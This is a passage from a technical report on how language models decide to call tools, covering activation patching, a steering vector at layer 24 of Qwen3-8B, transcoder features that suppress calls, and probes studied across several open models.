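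The third agent could still be following a slightly better rule, such as "Search for the latest event in a programme that is still running." Adding "before 2015" to the Chinese question tests this. The answer becomes 2013 and can't change, although the question still contains "last" and names an active programme. If the model knows that date and its log-odds stay at 9.2, the agent has learned a narrower rule than it seemed to. If the log-odds drop to about 6.2, the agent has handled one more unfamiliar combination correctly. That makes narrow rules less likely, but the agent could still be following a broader rule that takes dates into account.

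## Tracing the decision inside the model

Changing the prompt shows which inputs affect the call probability. A researcher who has a model's weights can also change its activations partway through a forward pass to find the layers and components that raise or lower the call token's logit. Gong and colleagues did this on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning switched off. The steering and copying results described earlier come from this work.

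### Pairs that differ in one verb

Gong and colleagues gave the model pairs of prompts that differed only in the verb. Each prompt offered a single tool, write_file, and asked the model to do something with a function in a named file. One prompt in each pair used an execution verb ("add", "build", "complete", "save" or "write"), and the other used an analysis verb ("discuss", "explore", "inspect", "review" or "study"). The team kept only pairs where the model called the tool for the execution verb and replied in text for the analysis verb. They used 300 pairs to build their measurements and 200 to test them.

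These verbs change whether the tool is needed, so they aren't cues as defined earlier. Writing a function into a file requires the file tool, but discussing the function doesn't. The experiment therefore traces how the model responds to a relevant difference between two requests.

The team mainly used **activation patching**, which copies activations from one prompt into the other. If patching an activation from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt makes the model call the tool, that activation held enough of the difference between the prompts to change the choice. Patching the last prompt position at layer 24 of 36 produced a tool call on all 200 held-out analysis prompts.

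A linear probe at the last prompt position could distinguish the two kinds of request with an AUROC above 0.9 as early as layer 1, long before layer 24. The team also used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into logits as if that layer were the last. With this method, the call logit first differed by more than 1 between the two kinds of request at layer 27. A probe that succeeds in an early layer may therefore be detecting the kind of request rather than the model's choice.

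### The tool-call vector

Patching copies everything that differs between two prompts. To isolate what the pairs have in common, Gong and colleagues averaged the difference at layer 24 over the 300 training pairs:

μ = mean over pairs of (h_execution − h_analysis)

They call μ the tool-call vector. They added it to the held-out analysis prompts and subtracted it from the held-out execution prompts, each time at layer 24 and the last prompt position only.

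| Change | Prompts | Call logit before | Call logit after | Prompts that began with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add μ | Analysis | 25.11 | 32.50 | 0% before, 100% after |
| Subtract μ | Execution | 32.28 | 24.80 | 100% before, 0% after |

Before μ was added or subtracted, the mean call logit differed by 7.17 between the two kinds of prompt. Adding μ raised the logit by 7.39 (1.03 times that gap), and subtracting it lowered the logit by 7.48 (1.04 times). This average vector therefore shifted the call logit about as much as changing the verb did.

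A large enough disturbance in any direction might change the output, so the team compared μ with random vectors of the same length. In a separate set of 300 test pairs, the random vectors left nearly all execution calls in place and usually caused no calls on analysis prompts. At layer 24, however, a random vector caused a call on 18.7% of analysis prompts, so disturbance alone can account for some calls at that layer, but far fewer than the 100% that μ caused. Vectors fitted at layer 22 were less effective than μ. They caused a call on 82.0% of analysis prompts and failed to prevent one on 45.7% of execution prompts.

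### Other tools and long conversations

The vector came from coding tasks with one tool, so it might have been specific to writing files. Gong and colleagues tested it on new pairs of requests for web search, database queries and email, 100 for each tool. They kept its direction and adjusted its length to match the typical difference between calling and not calling in each new domain. Adding it produced a call on every prompt where the model had begun its response with text, and subtracting it removed every call. With web_search, adding the vector recovered 93% of the original gap in the call logit, and subtracting it recovered 75%.

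The effect was weaker in the long customer-service conversations, which included a history of earlier calls. At its original length, the vector μ removed 36.7% of calls when subtracted and caused a call on 70.0% of text turns when added. Subtracting random vectors changed 1.5% of calls, and adding them changed no text turns. Yet subtracting μ lowered the mean call logit by 5.55, and adding it raised the logit by 19.42.

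Saturation can explain why most calls remain after a large fall in the logit. If the logit of a call at 0.998 falls by 5.55 and the other tokens' logits stay the same, its probability falls to 0.66, and greedy decoding still produces the call. Counting only the calls that disappeared would miss the vector's effect on this one. We can't calculate from the mean fall how many calls should have disappeared, because the fall varied between turns and the other logits may have changed too.

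Gong and colleagues also wrote 600 requests that imply a task without using an action verb, such as questions beginning "Is it true that" and statements of the form "I haven't gotten to ... yet". For 160 requests that led to a tool call, subtracting the vector removed 93.1% of the calls. Scaling the vector to 1.5 times its length removed all of them, while a random vector of that length removed 16.2%. So calls prompted by requests without any of the original verbs still depend on the same direction at layer 24.

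### Near-certainty with no tool described

The team then measured the call probability with different parts of the prompt scaffold present: the role instructions, the tool descriptions and the format template. They used the 200 held-out tasks with analysis verbs and with five verbs they considered neutral ("consider", "handle", "take", "use" and "process"). The last column is this report's own calculation, which converts each pair of averages to log-odds and subtracts them. It is only a rough figure because an average can hide very different individual probabilities.

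| Scaffold | Neutral request | Analysis request | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.8486 | 0.0038 | 7.3 |
| No tool description | 0.9521 | 0.4108 | 3.4 |
| Tool description replaced by neutral text of equal length | 0.7311 | 0.1553 | 2.7 |
| Format template alone | 1.0000 | 0.9952 | over 4.5 |
| No format template | 6.3 × 10^−7 | 8.3 × 10^−10 | 6.6 |
| Tool description alone | 1.9 × 10^−8 | 2.1 × 10^−11 | 6.8 |

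Adding the format template raises the mean call probability from almost zero to almost one. Without the template, the probability is below one in a million for both neutral and analysis requests, even when the prompt describes a tool. With the template but no tool description, it is 1.0000 for neutral requests and 0.9952 for analysis requests. A call probability near one is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model has judged a tool useful.

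Adding a tool description to the role instructions and template lowers the call probability from 0.9521 to 0.8486 for neutral requests and from 0.4108 to 0.0038 for analysis requests. Gong and colleagues conclude that the template creates the tendency to call and the description makes it sensitive to the request. The log-odds support this conclusion, because the difference between neutral and analysis requests is 6.6 to 7.3 with a tool description and smaller without one.

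But the log-odds show that the model still responds to the request when the template is alone. The two call probabilities then differ by only 0.005, but the average chance of starting with something else rises from at most 0.00005 to 0.0048, a factor of nearly 100. Saturation hides most of this effect in the probabilities. The same happens near zero, where the model without the format template is about 760 times as likely to start a call for a neutral request as for an analysis request, but both probabilities look like zero.

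For the Moon question, a developer can delete the description of web_search and keep the format template. If the log-odds of a call stay near 6.2, the description contributes little to the 0.998 probability of a call, and rewriting it is unlikely to reduce the searches.

### A default that some requests suppress

Gong and colleagues describe the model as calling a tool by default, a tendency that analysis requests suppress and execution requests leave mostly intact. A separate test on 300 tasks shows when the default applies.

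| Request | First token was a call | Mean call probability |
|---|---|---|
| Empty message, greeting or unrelated question | 0% | at most about 0.0005 |
| Task text with no verb | 32.3% | 0.331 |
| Analysis verb and task | 0% | 0.008 |
| Neutral verb and task | 86.7% | 0.855 |
| Execution verb and task | 100% | 0.9993 |
| Execution verb and task, no scaffold | 0% | below 10^−16 |

The default clearly isn't unconditional, because the model made no calls in response to a greeting, even with the full scaffold. It is also weaker than it appears from the neutral requests. When the team gave the task without any verb, the model called the tool in only about a third of cases. Requests to "handle" or "process" something are arguably requests for action, so a baseline built on them may already include some of the push attributed to the scaffold.

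The averages also don't establish that execution verbs merely leave the default unchanged. The rise from 0.855 to 0.9993 is small in probability, but it takes the odds from about 6 to 1 to about 1,400 to 1. That is a gain of 5.5 in log-odds, compared with a loss of 6.6 for the fall from 0.855 to 0.008. But if most neutral requests were already near 1 and a few were near 0, the execution verbs may have mattered only for those few. Checking this would require the log-odds of each task.

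The stronger evidence for suppression comes from inside the model. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and an MLP block, which transforms it at a single position. Gong and colleagues measured how far each component pushed the residual stream along μ. In layers 20 to 23, where most of the difference between the two kinds of request builds up, the MLP blocks supplied 77.7% of that push.

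To see what the MLP blocks were responding to, they used transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce an MLP block's output as a sum of many features, each of which adds a fixed direction to the residual stream in proportion to how active it is. A feature's contribution to the difference between execution and analysis requests is

κ = (a_execution − a_analysis) × w

where a is its average activity on each kind of request and w is how far one unit of activity pushes along μ. A feature can widen the difference in two ways. It can push towards a call and be more active on execution requests, or it can push away from a call and be more active on analysis requests. For example, a feature with activity 2 on execution requests, activity 10 on analysis requests and w = −0.3 has κ = (2 − 10) × (−0.3) = 2.4 (invented figures).

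Across the four layers, the contributions of features more active on analysis requests had a total size of 9.54, compared with 4.79 for features more active on execution requests. Layer 20 showed the opposite pattern, and layer 23 accounted for more than half of the net difference. Suppression is therefore the larger part, but about a third of the total comes from features more active on execution requests.

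The team labelled features by the requests that activated them and the words their directions favoured. One feature in layer 23, which was most active on "discuss" and "explore", favoured words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing". The 115 features associated with analysis requests and with not acting had the largest total contribution of any group. The group associated with execution requests was larger, with 292 features, but contributed less in total. The team assigned labels using fixed word rules, which left a third of the 640 features examined unlabelled, so the labels are only a rough guide to what the features do.

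Removing features is a better test of their effect. When Gong and colleagues switched off the five strongest suppressing features, the share of analysis prompts where the model began with a tool call rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. When they switched off five randomly chosen suppressing features from the same layers, the share was 2.5%. Five features out of 655,360 can change some choices, but the model still began with text on about three quarters of the prompts, so much of the suppression must come from other sources.

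Another test swapped the outputs of the MLP blocks in layers 20 to 23 between the two prompts of a pair. The analysis prompts then led to a call 95.0% of the time. The execution prompts still led to a call 93.0% of the time, even though the swap had moved them about three quarters of the way to the analysis state along μ. This fits a model calling a tool by default, since it produced text only when its state was close to the analysis end. Restoring only the position along μ, with the other changes left in place, brought back the original choices, with calls on 100% of execution prompts and none of the analysis prompts.

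### From the vector to the call token

The layers after layer 24 turn this state into a token. Gong and colleagues traced that step with **direct logit attribution**, which multiplies what each component adds to the residual stream by the output weights for the call token. The result is the component's direct contribution to the call logit.

Three attention heads, one in layer 29 and two in layer 33, contributed more on execution prompts than on analysis prompts. On execution prompts, they also attended more to the format template and less to the role instructions, although both types of prompt used the same scaffold. The strongest head added an average of 24.58 on execution prompts and 11.13 on analysis prompts. Adding μ at layer 24 raised the analysis average to 24.43 without changing the prompt text.

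A component's direct contribution can differ from its effect on the choice, because later layers also respond to its output. The direct contribution of one head in layer 25 differed by only 0.06 between the two kinds of prompt, but patching its output raised the share of analysis prompts that began with a call from 3.6% to 40.4%. For one of the layer 33 heads, the direct contribution differed by 3.32, but the share after patching was 2.4%. A developer who compared these two heads by direct contribution alone would have chosen to change the layer 33 head, which had much less effect on the choice.

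The change in the later heads suggests that μ does more than raise the call token's score. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* tests the same question directly for the choice between tools. It uses the difference between two tools' average activations to switch a call from one to the other, which worked for 56% to 78% of tool pairs across eight models. It compares this difference with a vector built from the output weights only to raise the target tool's score. Near the last layer, this vector switched at least as many calls, but in the middle layers of three models, the activation difference switched more. Part of the choice between tools therefore exists before the model scores their names.

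### Replication in other models

Gong and colleagues repeated the analysis on six more open models, fitting a new vector for each. In all seven models, patching the full state at the chosen layer produced a tool call on 93.5% to 100% of analysis prompts. The next table shows how well the vectors worked at their original length on customer-service conversations and on requests without action verbs. The last column is the total contribution of features more active on analysis requests, divided by the total contribution of features more active on execution requests.

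| Model | Calls removed, conversations | Calls caused, conversations | Calls removed, no action verb | Analysis features / execution features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% | 100.0% | 3.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% | 93.1% | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% | 100.0% | 2.41 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% | 100.0% | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% | 100.0% | 1.30 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% | 1.61 |
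| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.5% | 45.0% | 35.5% | 2.11 |

The ratio is above 1 in every model, so suppression is the larger part, though only slightly in Qwen3.5-9B. The vectors' effects are less consistent. Qwen3.5-4B's could remove calls from conversations but rarely cause them, and Granite's removed only about a third of calls on requests without action verbs.

Two details weaken the replication. In both Qwen3.5 models, the vector was applied at the input to the last of 32 layers, where it can work largely by changing the call token's score. In Qwen3.5-9B, a random vector at one and a half times the usual length removed 73.8% of calls on requests without action verbs, compared with 5.4% in Mistral's model. Much of the effect in Qwen3.5-9B at that strength may therefore come from general disturbance.

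### Vectors and probes based on tool need

The vectors above come from requests that differ in wording. *ASA* instead takes the difference between the average activations for requests labelled as needing a tool and those labelled as not needing one. The requests cover mathematics, code, search and translation. The next table shows the average effect on the token that opens a call when *ASA* adds or subtracts this direction at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

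| Strength | Direction | Change in logit | Change in probability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Added | +0.21 | +1.38 |
| 0.25 | Subtracted | −0.22 | −1.41 |
| 0.25 | Random | −0.004 | +0.11 |
| 1 | Added | +0.84 | +5.47 |
| 1 | Subtracted | −0.94 | −5.46 |
| 1 | Random | −0.05 | −0.22 |

The logit moves in the expected direction, and random vectors have little effect. The changes in probability apply only to these prompts, because their size depends on the starting probability. If a call started at 0.998, lowering its log-odds by 0.94 would reduce the probability to 0.995, a fall of 0.3 percentage points instead of 5.46.

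A probe at the same layer almost perfectly separated requests that needed a tool from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.9996. Yet the model called a tool on only 11.5% of the requests that needed one, and on 14.6% of those that didn't. *ASA* calls this a gap between representation and behaviour. However, the two groups of requests came from public datasets filtered by rules, so they may differ in wording, and a text-only baseline might do nearly as well as the probe.

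Steering alone didn't make the calls more selective. At a strength of 4, adding the vectors to every request raised the call rate to 36.5% where a tool was needed and 50.0% where it wasn't. The full method uses the probe's high-confidence predictions as a gate, adding the vectors when they indicate that a tool is needed and subtracting them when they indicate that none is. This gave rates of 35.4% and 5.2%, so the selectivity came from the gate. The extra calls were also less reliable, since the share naming an acceptable tool fell from 96% to 74%.

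*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) reports a more selective effect. Qwen3-4B answered only 29% of a set of factual questions correctly but searched for almost none of them. Adding a steering vector made it search more, mostly for questions about less popular subjects, which it couldn't answer. Before steering, its tendency to search barely varied with popularity. If that tendency was measured as a probability close to zero, the log-odds may already have been higher for the difficult questions. A vector that raised all the log-odds equally would then push those questions over the threshold first.

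Probes can also use features from sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but break down the activations themselves instead of reproducing what an MLP block does. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) used these features to predict, before each step of an agent's task, whether the step needed a tool and whether the coming call was low, medium or high risk. The labels for need came from the correct next action in the dataset, so they don't show whether the particular model could have done the step without a tool.

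| Model | Need, accuracy | Risk, accuracy | Risk, accuracy of always guessing "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75.3% | 90.3% | 88.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.4% | 88.5% | 86.7% |

About half the steps needed a tool, so the need probes did much better than chance. The risk probes barely improved on guessing "low" every time (calculated here from Tatsat and Shater's counts), although they identified about 70% of the high-risk calls. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate on held-out steps from the same dataset, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the sparse features because a person can inspect them. The strongest features for need had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", which suggests that the probes detect the kinds of text that tend to accompany tool calls. Removing the strongest features changed the probe's prediction for GPT-OSS in up to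 4 of 10 steps, but as Tatsat and Shater acknowledge, this tested the probe, not the model's choice.

In *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash before the command is written*, a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, Sarfati studied a larger model, a coding agent with 320 billion parameters (18 billion active per token). A probe at the call token predicted whether the command that followed would change an existing file, with an AUROC of 0.986 on code repositories it hadn't seen in training and 0.978 on calls where the model had written no reasoning. Because an earlier probe had mostly detected which tool was coming, Sarfati compared each file-changing command with a harmless one of the same type.

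This result is credible as a prediction, but it doesn't show how the model chose, because Sarfati didn't alter the activations. The language model used for comparison was also given only the reasoning text, while the probe's activations could reflect the whole conversation. The result does show that a call token with a probability near 1 can precede very different actions, and that the activations may already contain information about which one is coming.

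### A learned rule or a response to meaning

The tool-call vector looks like part of a learned rule. When the format template is present, the model tends to call a tool whenever it receives a task, and a single direction in its activations can turn that tendency off. The tendency persists even when no tool is described and weighing the benefits of a call would make little sense. Most of the results on coding tasks fit the rule "call a tool unless the request is for analysis".

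But a rule based only on verbs is too simple. In one experiment, Gong and colleagues paired each of two verbs with each of two tools and counted the tool calls over 100 requests for each pair.

| Verb | write_file available | submit_review available |
|---|---|---|
| "Write" | 100% | 34% |
| "Review" | 4% | 100% |

The verb "review" suppressed the call when the only tool wrote files, but always led to a call when the tool submitted reviews. The model's response to the verb therefore depended on what the tool was for. A simpler explanation is that the model matched the verb to the same word in the tool's name. Word matching can't explain why "save" and "build" led to calls to write_file, but the experiment would be more convincing if the review tool's name didn't contain "review", as with "send_feedback".

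The requests without action verbs are weaker evidence that the model responds to meaning. Subtracting the vector removed most of the calls, which shows that different kinds of request depend on a shared state late in the computation. But any process that ends in a call must eventually raise the call token's logit, so a shared state there is compatible with a simple rule, a sophisticated rule or deliberation. Gong and colleagues say that the transfer doesn't establish that explicit and implicit requests produce the state in the same way.

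The vector is compact, but the computation that produces and reads it is spread across many components. The team searched for a small set of components that could account for the choice and found 18 in Qwen3-8B whose saved outputs reproduced it fully. But random sets of the same size reproduced 98% of it, so those 18 weren't special in that respect. With a different method, the team had to retain 100,000 connections between components to recover 81% of the difference between the two kinds of request. The computation could involve several steps that weigh different features of the request, or it could be a simple rule that the network implements redundantly.

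The evidence covers a narrow range of choices. The perfect flip rates on coding tasks come from pairs selected because the verb already changed the output, and Gong and colleagues report no confidence intervals. All seven models are open, with 4 to 24 billion parameters. The team traced how the state forms for explicit verbs only. They measured only the first token and did not check whether the resulting calls were useful. Qwen3-8B ran without written reasoning, which might have changed its choices, and steering flipped fewer choices in the reasoning models discussed earlier.

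None of the one-verb pairs compares a question the model can answer with one it can't, which is the difference that matters for the Moon question. A developer with an open model could make that comparison with the questions about the last Apollo and Chinese landings. If their log-odds differ, patching activations from one question into the other would show at which layers and positions the difference arises. If both are at 6.2, there is no difference in the choice to trace. The developer could instead record activations on many similar-looking questions, subtract the average for those the model can answer from the average for those it can't, and add the resulting vector to the activations for the Apollo question. If this raised the call's log-odds much more than random vectors of the same length did, the later layers can respond to information about whether a call is needed, and the developer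 would look for the fault in the earlier layers that fail to supply it.
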